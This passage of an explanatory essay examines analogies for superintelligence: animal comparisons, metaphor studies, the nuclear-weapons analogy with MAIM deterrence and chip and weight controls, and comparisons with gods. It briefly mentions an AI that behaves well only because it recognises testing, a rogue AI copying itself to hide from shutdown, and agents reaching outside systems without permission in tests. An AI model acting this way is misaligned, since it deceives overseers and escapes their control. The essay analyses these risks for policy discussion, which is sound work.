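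He also thought people chose their comparisons selectively. The researcher Ajeya Cotra had compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young and still tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asked why a golden retriever was not an equally valid comparison. He accepted that the chimpanzee comparison shows how friendly behaviour *could* mislead us, but not that it gives any reason to expect that it will. He objected in the same way to a popular comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet people want many other things, and some researchers infer that AI systems will also end up with goals that their training did not aim at. Barnett asked why they did not compare AI training to the way a person learns during a lifetime.

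Bartha's test supports Barnett's complaint about the chimpanzee analogy. Hand-reared chimpanzees become dangerous largely because they inherit a wild animal's temperament, and an AI has no such inheritance. But the retriever analogy fails too. Retrievers are gentle because breeders chose gentle parents over many generations. AI developers also select for friendly behaviour, but a capable AI might behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested, a problem dog breeders don't face. Whether AI systems will do this depends on how training works, which neither animal helps to explain.

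Other reassuring comparisons have similar problems. Some people think of AI as a tool like Google Maps, which has never gone out of control. Cotra answered that programmers decided what Google Maps should do and wrote the code for it, whereas developers do not build modern AI systems that way. This difference matters because the tool's predictability comes from its design. Some optimists compare training an AI to bringing up a child, with the advantage that developers can inspect and adjust everything in the AI's "brain". A critic asked whether children are born with tendencies that make them easier to teach, and whether it matters that an AI might become far more powerful than its teachers.

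In a passage about his own expectations, Barnett wrote that AIs would be "born directly into our society" and fill roles shaped for humans. One reader objected that this was also an analogy, comparing AIs to children, and was more misleading because it was not openly stated. Barnett answered that he had meant the passage to be evocative and had kept it apart from his argument. Another reader pointed out that nobody has a detailed model of future AI to use instead of analogies, and that phrases like "straightforward extrapolation" can hide the reasoning that an open analogy reveals.

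Another objection was that a comparison can be judged only by the particular point it is used to make. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, and that comparison isn't bad just because fields are not made of string. One reader argued that aliens are a safer comparison than today's chatbots, because everyone knows we cannot predict aliens, whereas chatbots may make us overconfident. Barnett replied that the word "alien" often makes people think of a specific Hollywood creature bent on extermination.

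These replies show that people can't reason about an unfamiliar technology without analogies, but Barnett had not asked them to. He allowed analogies for explaining ideas, and also as evidence if people counted all the relevant cases and not just the frightening ones. The replies do little to weaken his main point, that we can't learn how probable something is from a vivid comparison, but they do show that his preferred alternative, detailed argument about AI itself, also has to rely on untested assumptions.

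### Metaphors in law and policy

A comparison can affect decisions even when nobody offers it as proof. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a review by Matthijs Maas, lists 55 ways of describing AI, including as a brain, an alien, a slave, a weapon, a god and the new electricity. Maas argues that such descriptions influence what engineers build, what scholars study, which problems reach politicians, which solutions they consider, and how courts apply the law.

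Copyright cases show how much can depend on the choice of analogy. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called these systems collage tools that store compressed copies of their work. Defenders compared the systems to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. A judge who accepts the first description will probably see copying, while one who accepts the second may see something the law allows. An American law that protects websites from liability for what their users post might also cover a chatbot if courts treat it like a search engine, but not if they treat it like an author.

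Metaphors also affect institutions. The American military spent over a decade describing the internet as "cyberspace", another domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space. According to Maas, this expanded the military's role in computer security and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. People who propose an international body for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the nuclear inspectorate, are implicitly comparing AI to nuclear technology.

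These histories don't prove that the metaphors caused the decisions, because people often pick a metaphor to suit what they already want. Social media companies, for instance, resisted the label "media company", which could have brought them under different rules. Maas recommends asking which features a metaphor for AI emphasises, which it leaves out, what other comparison was available, and which rules each would support. He does not claim that one metaphor is correct.

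### Beasts, viruses and crime

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, tested whether a metaphor changes opinions by giving people a short report about rising crime in a fictional city. Both versions of the report contained the same statistics, but one described crime as a beast preying on the city and the other as a virus infecting it. In the first of five experiments, about three-quarters of those who read about a beast proposed more policing or punishment, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. Most people in both groups therefore favored enforcement, and most of the rest proposed social reforms.

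Participants did not think the metaphor had influenced them, and pointed to the statistics instead. National Geographic's *Is crime a virus or a beast?* reports that the effect disappeared when the metaphor came at the end of the text. Asking people to think of synonyms for "beast" or "virus" before they read the report also had no effect. The metaphor seems to have worked by shaping how people understood the facts that followed.

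Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, argued that the original design left room for other explanations. They ran four experiments, adding a version of the text without either metaphor. In two of the experiments, they also asked people about their preferences before showing them the text. They found no difference between the effects of the two metaphors. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever version they saw.

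The original researchers then repeated their studies and found an effect again, although public opinion about crime had shifted by then. They also questioned the new control text, because replacing a metaphor with a plain word also changes the sentence's meaning and vividness. That objection has some force, but it does not explain why the beast and the virus produced the same results in the four experiments. If one word does change people's views on crime, the effect is probably small and easily lost. Most people already have opinions about crime. They might be easier to influence on a subject as unfamiliar as superintelligence, but experiments about crime can't show this.

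### How Americans describe AI

Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked 12,933 Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like … because …". They recruited about a thousand people online in each of twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024, and checked that the samples matched the population in age, sex, education and ethnicity. They removed answers that looked as if ChatGPT had written them, which left about 11,800. They then used software to group these by meaning and merged the groups by hand into 20 common metaphors.

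| Metaphor | Share of answers | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | No clear change |
| Brain | 10% | No clear change |
| Search engine | 9% | Fell |
| Assistant | 8% | Rose |
| Robot | 8% | Rose |
| Computer | 7% | Fell |
| Genie or other magical being | 4% | No clear change |
| God | 1% | Rose |
| Thief | 0.5% | No clear change |

Weapons do not appear among the 20 metaphors, and only 141 people compared AI to a god. The comparisons that dominate debates about superintelligence were therefore rare among the public. But the survey question was about how AI works, not what it might do in the future, so most people were probably thinking of chatbots. The rise in the god metaphor is also based on about a dozen answers a month.

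The clearest trend was towards describing AI as a person. To measure this, the researchers used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it" in each answer. Human-like metaphors became 34% more common. A separate score for warmth rose by 41%, while a score for competence fell by 8%.

People's metaphors for AI were also correlated with how much they trusted it. Together, age, sex, ethnicity, the date and how often people used AI explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the metaphors, and scores for how warm, competent and human-like they made AI seem, raised this to 21%. People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who called it a thief tended to trust it less. Cheng and colleagues stress that their survey cannot show which came first, since a person who already trusts AI may choose a flattering comparison. Separate experiments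 have tested whether thinking about God affects trust in AI.

An experiment suggests that flattering descriptions of an AI system can lower people's opinion of it once they have used it. In 2020 Pranav Khadpe and colleagues asked 260 people to plan something with a chatbot, after describing it with metaphors that ranged from a toddler to a trained professional. Hidden human operators wrote the chatbot's replies without knowing which description each person had read. People who expected less rated the chatbot more highly afterwards. Yet when asked which system they would like to try, potential users preferred the ones that sounded more competent.

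## The comparison with nuclear and other weapons

Although the American public rarely compares AI to a weapon, people who build AI or make policy about it often do, and usually they mean the atomic bomb. Gibbons writes in War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) that this analogy appears to have won out over at least fifty others. People use it to make five different claims:

- AI could be as destructive as nuclear weapons.
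- AI will help people make weapons.
- Building advanced AI is like the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that produced the first atomic bombs.
- Rival countries will deter each other from building superintelligence, as they deter each other from nuclear attack.
- Inspectors can control the ingredients of AI as they control uranium.

Each claim relies on a different feature of nuclear history, so a person can reasonably accept one and reject the rest.

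### Destructive power

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and hundreds of researchers signed it. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, had gone further in 2018, telling a conference that AI was far more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

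The statement ranks AI beside nuclear war as a problem, but it doesn't claim that AI works like a bomb. The Hiroshima bomb released as much energy as about 15,000 tons of TNT, and its heat, blast and radiation killed roughly 100,000 people. Software releases no such energy, so an AI can kill only through something else, such as people it persuades, machines it controls or a disease that someone makes with its help. By Bartha's test, the bomb's record therefore doesn't support the claim that AI could kill as many people. That claim depends on what a superintelligence could do and what resources it could get.

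A sufficiently capable superintelligence might do more harm than a nuclear war. A 2022 study led by the climate scientist Lili Xia estimated that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine. That would still leave a few billion survivors. A superintelligence with the goal of killing everyone could keep trying to kill them, which nuclear weapons can't do on their own.

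The famine in Xia's estimate comes from nuclear winter. Smoke from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere and block sunlight, and harvests would fail even in countries that no bomb had hit. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, argues that AI resembles nuclear winter more than nuclear war because it disrupts global systems in complex and uncertain ways. This comparison suits harms that build up through many separate failures, such as those in finance, news and electricity supply. It suits a single AI pursuing a plan less well, because such an AI could respond to people's countermeasures in a way that smoke cannot.

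Such cascades are also hard to forecast. Scientists worked out the theory of nuclear winter only in the early 1980s, almost forty years after Hiroshima. In 1991 some of them warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might ruin harvests in South Asia, but the smoke stayed too low in the atmosphere to have that effect.

### Weapons that AI could help people make

The claim that AI will help people make weapons is about cause and effect, so researchers can test it without any analogy. Current Affairs quotes Amodei's warning that AI could put a "genius in everyone's pocket", able to guide an untrained person through the work of a virologist. Few people now know how to make a dangerous virus, and very few of them would want to release one. Suppose that one person in 100,000 has the skill, one in a million has the wish, and the two are unrelated. Among eight billion people, we would expect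 fewer than one person (0.08) to have both. If AI gave everyone the skill, we would expect 8,000 people to have both. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a little help matters so much when millions of people can get it.

How much AI helps in practice is less clear, because laboratory work takes skill that is hard to learn from text. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists when it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, but it used a harmless vaccine strain and nobody fell ill. In a randomised trial with AI models from mid-2025, about 150 beginners spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks like those needed to make a virus. Those with AI were not significantly more likely to complete the core series of tasks than those with only the internet, though they did somewhat better on most individual tasks. Models have improved a lot since then, so the trial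 may understate what they can do now.

Biological weapons are in some ways a better comparison than the bomb. Germs copy themselves, so a thief needs only a tiny sample. A contagious disease may also spread back to the country that released it. The same laboratory can make vaccines or weapons, which makes agreements hard to verify. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned such weapons but created no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

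The United States gave up its biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because President Nixon's advisers thought germs were unreliable weapons. Governments may be willing to renounce a weapon they can't control. They might find superintelligence harder to renounce, because it could also bring wealth and new medicines.

The comparison with germs has limits too. A virus needs living hosts, and quarantine works partly because the virus cannot plan a way around it. A rogue AI would need computers, which people could disconnect if they found them, but it could copy itself within hours and look for places to hide.

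### A new Manhattan Project

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. War on the Rocks reports that the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write in *Superintelligence Strategy* that several "AI Manhattan Projects" are already under way with corporate money. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. According to Minval Politika's Russian version of a September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, Amodei recommends the book *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* to his employees. He has also compared himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who first thought of a nuclear chain reaction.

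The comparison is fair in terms of the scale of spending. Hendrycks and colleagues put the cost of the Manhattan Project at 0.4% of American GDP. The same share today would be about $120 billion, and large American technology companies together already spend more than that each year on data centres.

AI development is organised very differently from the Manhattan Project, which made one product in secret for one customer. AI companies have many customers and need to reach more, and *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) points out that private firms lead the research. A government that took over this work would have to separate a weapons programme from products that hospitals, banks and schools use every day. Nuclear technology also has peaceful uses, but outside medicine and research it is mostly used to generate electricity.

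The Manhattan Project is also a warning that a race can continue after the reason for starting it has gone. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written by Szilard, telling President Roosevelt that Germany might be building an atomic bomb. The German programme never got close to one. Allied investigators found strong evidence of this in late 1944, but the American project went on, and Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist known to have left it for reasons of conscience. Einstein later called signing the letter his greatest regret. *Narratives as catalysts of catastrophic trajectories* compares the letter's warning with the argument of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that the United States must build AGI before China does. The German case does not show that China is behind in AI.

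Whether a country should race to build superintelligence depends on what happens if every country does. In the newspaper column *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth compares two models from game theory. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the worst result for each is a crash, so a driver who is sure that the other will not swerve should swerve. If superintelligence would give the winner control of the world, the race resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma. If whoever builds it first is likely to lose control of it, the race resembles Chicken, and a country gains nothing by speeding up in response to a rival. Much of the disagreement about racing China is over how likely that loss of control is.

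### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation. Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) explains that when both sides have weapons that would survive a first strike, the near-certainty of devastating revenge deters each from attacking. This is mutual assured destruction, or MAD. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a similar balance, which they call "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), will stop countries from making a bid for superintelligence. Their argument has four steps:

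1. A country that rushes to build a superintelligence endangers its rivals whether or not it keeps control. If it does, it could dominate them, and if it does not, the AI threatens everyone.
2. Rivals therefore have a strong motive to stop the project before it succeeds.
3. They also have the means. Spies and hackers could quietly ruin a training run, and missiles could destroy a data centre.
4. Each country expects such sabotage, so none makes the attempt.

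Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments make clear in advance how they would escalate. They also want data centres to be far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people, and governments to be open enough about what happens inside the centres for rivals to feel safe.

They take the danger of domination seriously because a superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence. It might find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design defences that stop a retaliatory strike. The limits on building things would slow this down. Seawater absorbs light and radio waves within a short distance, so tracking submarines across an ocean would probably take a vast number of sensors as well as better analysis. But a rival might be frightened into acting long before anyone had installed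 the sensors.

MAIM differs from MAD in an important way. MAD threatens to punish an attack after it happens, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a project before it finishes. Suppose that success would be worth G to a country, that sabotage would cost it L, and that its rivals have a probability p of finding the project and stopping it. On average the attempt pays off if (1 − p) × G is greater than p × L. To deter it, the rivals therefore need

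p > G/(G + L)

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), a country that attacks risks losing its cities. If that loss is 99 times as bad as victory is good, even a 1% chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attack. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a country that tries to build superintelligence may risk only a wrecked data centre and some lost time. If superintelligence is worth nine times as much as that loss, rivals need a 90% chance of stopping the project to deter it. If they have an 80% chance of noticing the project in time and an 80% chance of then sabotaging it successfully, their chance of stopping it is only 64%.

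Critics doubt that the probability would be high enough, partly because nobody has defined a bid for dominance. Companies release better models every few months, and the same data centre can serve customers one day and train a much more powerful AI the next. A government may therefore start a war over an ordinary product, or wait until it is too late to act. Defenders can answer that nuclear powers also left their thresholds vague, but everyone could at least recognise a nuclear attack. There may be no equally clear sign that an AI project has become dangerous.

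Rivals might also fail to notice the decisive step. Satellite images can show a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city, but not what its chips are computing. In 2025 the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued that superintelligence is too hard to observe for this kind of deterrence to work, since an important advance may come from a better method rather than a bigger data centre. Spies inside the company could help, but only if they understood what they saw and their government believed them.

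Sabotage may not work for long. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009, but Iran soon replaced them. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger and more secret weapons programme. AI developers can keep copies of a model in several places, so losing one data centre need not force them to start again. The United States and China, unlike Iran and Iraq, could also respond to sabotage with nuclear weapons. The risk of war makes trying to build a superintelligence more dangerous, but it also makes rivals less willing to carry out a threat of sabotage.

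MAIM might therefore slow a huge and visible project, but it is much less reliable than MAD. It would work better if governments believed that they might lose control of their own superintelligence, because they would then see less value in building one. MAIM can deter only governments, so threatening the country that built an AI achieves nothing once the AI has escaped.

### Uranium, chips and model weights

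Altman and two OpenAI colleagues wrote in 2023 that superintelligence would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Hassabis also cited the agency as a model when an interviewer asked him about the Oppenheimer comparison (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*). In January 2026 Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has proposed a treaty under which only countries with good enough AI laws could own powerful chips.

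Uranium suits inspectors because it is scarce in the form that bombs require. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, and bomb makers usually want about 90%. Getting there takes a large and expensive plant. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as roughly the amount from which someone could make a bomb. Its inspectors can then do the accounts for each site:

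missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock

If the answer is clearly above zero, some uranium has gone somewhere that it should not be.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that AI chips are similar to uranium in strategic importance, and propose that governments track them in much the same way, by recording shipments, keeping inventories and using chips that report their own location. The comparison is good in several respects. Only a few factories can make the most advanced chips, large numbers of them use enough power to be noticeable, and the same record-keeping works because chips do not multiply in storage. But enforcement is imperfect, and researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips to China in 2024.

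A more basic problem is that the number of chips an AI needs keeps falling, while the amount of uranium a bomb needs depends mainly on physics. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that better methods had been halving the computing power language models needed to reach a given performance about every eight months. If that continued, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 550 in five years. Inspectors would have to watch ever smaller data centres just to control abilities that already exist.

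A trained model's weights, the numbers it learned, are much harder to control than uranium. A thief who copies them leaves the originals in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. Dnes.bg's Bulgarian summary of the *Foreign Affairs* essay also contrasts bomb materials, which inspectors can trace, with AI models, which people can copy and adapt. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit connection.

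| | Highly enriched uranium | Advanced AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount that matters | About 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for one bomb | Thousands for training, far fewer to run a copy | One copy |
| How others get it | Build a plant, buy it or steal it | Buy or smuggle them | Copy a file |
| What inspectors can look for | Missing material, radiation, traces of enrichment | Missing chips, heavy power use | Signs of a break-in, if there are any |
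| After one use | Gone | Ready for use again | Ready for use again |

Safeguards on chips could therefore work fairly well before someone trains a dangerous model, and they might limit how many copies a thief could run afterwards, but they could not recover stolen weights. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this difference, since they ask for separate security measures to prevent the theft of weights. Several companies give up control over who has their weights from the start by publishing them for anyone to download.

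### What researchers have borrowed from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It groups them by the problem they address: the early years of a powerful technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

Studies of the early years of nuclear research mostly report failures. One, by Grace, found that Szilard's attempts to keep fission research secret had limited or ambiguous success at best. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its extreme security. He infers that AI developers should not put off safety research until just before they succeed, because rivals would be close behind and would leave little time for it.

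In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States offered to hand control of nuclear technology to an international body, but the Soviet Union refused. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Soviet leaders saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded two decades later, once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted fewer nuclear states. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the leading AI powers will agree to much until they too share an idea of what stability means. Eoghan Stafford and colleagues modelled technology races and found that investing in safety can increase risk by encouraging competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner.

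Hatz acknowledges many differences between AI and nuclear weapons, including AI's wide range of uses, the leading role of private companies, the difficulty of detecting software, and disagreement about the risks. She concludes that the comparison is still valuable because researchers often use it in ways that do not require a close similarity. Nuclear history provides concepts for describing how rivals behave, such as deterrence, and examples of policies that are unlikely to work for AI. It also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, since governments once seriously considered giving up control of the bomb.

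The examples support much of this. Boudreaux's lesson about fairness, for instance, depends on how governments treat an offer from a stronger rival and has little to do with uranium. But Hatz included only studies that engaged closely with a nuclear case or theory and used nuclear history to make recommendations for AI. Researchers who thought the comparison was worthless would rarely have written such a study, so her review is better evidence of how people can use the analogy than of how often it misleads them. Making radical proposals respectable also has a drawback, because nuclear history lends respectability to a crash programme to build superintelligence as well as to a plan for international control.

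### Unknown yield and uncertain command

Yudkowsky, who considers AI the greater danger, has listed ways in which nuclear weapons are less alarming. They are not smarter than humanity, and they do not copy or improve themselves. Scientists understand how they work and can calculate how powerful a bomb will be before detonating it.

The last of these is only roughly true. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to release the energy of about six million tons of TNT. It released fifteen million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. The fallout sickened islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Still, AI developers generally can't predict dangerous abilities even to within that factor of two and a half. They often discover what a model can do only when they test it, and sometimes users discover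 it later.

The physics of chain reactions shows how much more the bomb's designers knew. Each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that can split others. If each split causes k more on average, n rounds multiply the number by kⁿ. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. In a bomb with a k of 2, 80 rounds would split about 10²⁴ nuclei, roughly half a kilogram of uranium, in less than a millionth of a second. As his team built the first reactor in Chicago in 1942, Enrico Fermi measured the neutrons and calculated in advance which layer would make the reaction sustain itself.

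People also compare an AI that improves itself to a nuclear chain reaction, where k would measure how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. The analogy explains the idea well, but nobody has measured k for AI research, and it could change as computing power or experiments became scarce. Wartime physicists calculated that an atomic explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere, because the burning air would lose heat faster than it produced it, but no one can do a similar calculation for an intelligence explosion.

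Yudkowsky's point that bombs are not smart matters for command. A warhead cannot make decisions, so the government that owns it decides whether to use it. American doctrine calls for "surety", which War on the Rocks explains as keeping weapons safe, secure and under positive control. Many warheads have coded locks that prevent unauthorized detonation. A lock on a superintelligence would also have to stop the superintelligence itself from getting around it. In 2026 several leading developers reported that AI agents had reached outside systems without permission during tests.

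Kluth thinks Cold War metaphors fail here. The rivals in those metaphors were all people with a dangerous technology, but an AI that acts by itself would be another rival. This also affects any plan to win a race to superintelligence. Unlike the first country to build an atomic bomb, the first to build a superintelligence might have no reliable way to control it.

In War on the Rocks, Gibbons compares the heads of today's AI companies with the American president, who can order a nuclear strike alone. A chief executive who releases a model cannot kill millions in half an hour, as a nuclear strike can, but could enable other people to do great harm later. Voters can remove a president and officers can refuse an illegal order, whereas company leaders answer mainly to investors. Gibbons therefore calls for regulation that covers every developer.

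### Too alarming or too reassuring

Some critics find the nuclear comparison too dramatic. Horowitz and Kahn argue that a nuclear framework inflates expectations about AI and distracts governments from practical rules for particular sectors. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, expects AGI to develop like other innovations that do not work by physical force, and to add to existing dangers instead of replacing them. Their objection is strong for most current uses of AI. A hospital that uses a model to read scans needs rules for medical devices and would gain very little from arms inspections. The objection is weaker for superintelligence, which by definition would not stay within one sector.

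Other critics think the comparison makes the problem look too easy. The *Foreign Affairs* essay, in Minval Politika's version, argues that it overstates how well nuclear controls have worked. President Kennedy predicted in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade. Only nine have them today, but not only because of treaties and inspections. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes under American pressure, Sweden and Switzerland found theirs too expensive, and Argentina and Brazil changed course after becoming democracies. Countries that were determined enough, such as India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, got the bomb anyway.

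The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is also partly due to luck. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American planners prepared an invasion without knowing how many Soviet nuclear weapons were on the island, and a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo. If chance played a part, copying the methods used to prevent nuclear war would not guarantee the same result for AI. The methods may still have helped. Nuclear states have had a hotline, inspections and arms treaties for decades, and it is hard to see how these states would have been safer without them.

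Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, also argues that traditional arms control is ill-suited to AGI. As one alternative, it proposes an "AI cartel" to distinguish military from civilian uses. Such a cartel would face the same difficulty as a new Manhattan Project, because the same model can do both military and civilian work. In their podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), LaRoche and Panda argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks.

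The *Foreign Affairs* essay adds that AI has had no event like Hiroshima to turn an abstract fear into political action. Hiroshima made the danger undeniable, but effective agreements took much longer. The Baruch Plan failed within a year or so, the first treaty limiting nuclear tests came in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. By then the superpowers had tens of thousands of warheads. An AI disaster might therefore lead to years of argument before any controls were in place. People who expect a superintelligence to win the first serious contest doubt that anyone would survive to have that argument.

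## The comparison with gods, genies and demons

People who want to compare superintelligence with something that, unlike a nuclear bomb, has plans of its own often choose a god, a genie or a demon. Philosophers and storytellers worked out what such beings could do and how dealings with them go wrong long before computers existed, so the comparisons can be checked in some detail.

### The attributes of God

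Classical theism, the account of God that Jewish, Christian and Muslim philosophers developed in the Middle Ages, includes five attributes that also come up in talk about superintelligence.

| Attribute | Meaning | Would a superintelligence have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Omnipotence | Power to do anything that involves no contradiction | No, though it could do much that people cannot |
| Omniscience | Knowledge of every truth | No, though it could know far more than anyone |
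| Omnipresence | Presence to everything, everywhere | No, but networks and copies could give it a weak version |
| Eternity | Existence outside time, or without beginning or end | No, but it could outlast any person |
| Perfect goodness | Never wanting or doing wrong | Nothing about its abilities settles this |

Even God's power has limits on the usual definition. Thomas Aquinas argued in the thirteenth century that omnipotence covers only what is possible without contradiction. A well-known puzzle is whether God could make a stone too heavy for God to lift. On Aquinas's view, the description of the stone contradicts itself, so being unable to make it is not a weakness. For the same reason, he thought God could not undo the past. Some philosophers thought God could do more, including René Descartes, who wrote that God had been free to make the radii of a circle unequal.

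Like Aquinas's God, a superintelligence would be bound by logic, but it would also be bound by physics. A God who created the speed of light could change it, whereas a machine could not send signals faster than light. But a being can fall far short of omnipotence and still astonish people. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low* gives the example of Trevor Rainbolt, famous for recognising places from photographs, who correctly identified a picture of plain blue sky as Indonesia. The video of his feats presumably leaves out his misses. Still, people watching a superintelligence would have trouble telling from its successes how close it was to any hard limit.

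Omniscience is even further out of reach. Every computer program either eventually stops or runs forever, and an omniscient being would know which. Turing proved that no machine has a method for getting all these answers right. An omniscient being would also know the contents of every letter that someone burned unread, and next year's weather, which a machine that has to measure the present cannot predict because of chaos, as Heninger and Johnson argued.

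The sixth-century philosopher Boethius described eternity as having the whole of an endless life at once. Aquinas compared God to someone on a height who sees the entire road, while a traveller on it cannot see who is coming behind. In *Superintelligence May Be Smart, but it Will Never Be Divine*, Spencer (2025) correctly argues, from a Christian standpoint, that a superintelligence would be bound by time like everything else that people make. He adds that it would therefore have no true sense of meaning, because the future gives the present its significance. This second claim will persuade only readers who already accept revelation, since people don't know the future either, and Spencer thinks they share in this meaning only because God reveals what is to come.

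Aquinas held that God is everywhere, with all things open to his sight and subject to his power. A superintelligence could see and act only where it had sensors, machines or helpers. The International Telecommunication Union estimated that 2.2 billion people were still offline in 2025.

In an essay for the website HighExistence, Brown claims that a superintelligence could meet, or already meets, the standard definition of God, though he leaves open whether it would be perfectly good. He is right to leave that open, but wrong about the other four attributes.

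### Whether great ability brings goodness

Believers in a good God take God's power to be safe by definition, but nothing in the definition of a superintelligence makes it safe. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which he set out in 2012, holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. For example, the same knowledge of biology can help someone design a vaccine or a poison, and having that knowledge does not make them want to do either.

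The philosopher Richard Swinburne has given the best argument on the other side, though he was writing about God. He holds that perfect goodness follows from omniscience and perfect freedom. A being that knows everything knows what is right, and if no irrational urge can influence it, nothing will stop it from acting on that knowledge. If he is right, one might hope that a machine would become morally better as it learned more.

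The argument depends on two disputed assumptions: that there are moral truths to know, and that knowing one is enough to move a mind with no contrary urges. Even if both are true, the argument doesn't apply well to a machine, because training would give the machine goals that could act as the urges Swinburne's God lacks. People often do things they know are wrong, and a machine with such goals might do the same.

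Barta (2023), in *The Tri-Opti Compatibility Problem for Godlike Superintelligence*, reaches the gloomier conclusion, by another route, that no machine could be as capable, as knowledgeable and as well aligned with ethics as physics allows, all at the same time. These are his physically possible versions of omnipotence, omniscience and perfect goodness. He infers that they conflict because, when an engineering design is already at its limit, improving one quality usually means giving up some of another. He describes ways in which the last increment of knowledge or power might make a machine less good. For instance, the final experiment in particle physics might destroy whoever ran it, or a mind might reason its way to the view that nothing matters.

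He allows that the maxima might coincide, but thinks anyone who claims they do should have to prove it. Even if he is right, the trade-off matters only near the limit. No engine can be both the lightest and the most powerful possible, yet engineers keep building engines that are lighter and more powerful than earlier ones. His argument counts against a perfect machine, but doesn't settle whether a merely superhuman one would be good or bad.

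A superintelligent AI would be more like the gods of Greek myth than the God of the philosophers. In the *Iliad*, the mortal Diomedes wounds Aphrodite, and Hera has Zeus put to sleep so that he won't notice what is happening in the war. These gods are strong, quarrelsome and fallible, and people cannot count on their goodwill. Most writers who call a future AI "god-like" seem to mean a being of this kind, and the proof that no machine can be omniscient does not refute that comparison.

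### Warnings, promises and idols

In April 2023 the investor Ian Hogarth used the phrase "God-like AI" as a warning in the *Financial Times*, because he thought the abbreviation "AGI" did not convey how much was at stake. He meant a superintelligent computer that learns by itself and can transform the world around it. This definition includes great power and independence, but none of the five attributes. In June 2023 the British government chose him to lead its new AI taskforce.

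Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had worked on self-driving cars at Google and Uber, also compared AI to a god, but as something to welcome. In 2017 he told *Wired* about Way of the Future, a church he had founded to promote "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". He said it would not be a god that makes lightning or causes hurricanes, but asked what else people would call something a billion times smarter than the smartest human. He closed the church a few years later and gave its roughly $175,000 to a civil rights charity. In 2023 he said he was reviving the church.

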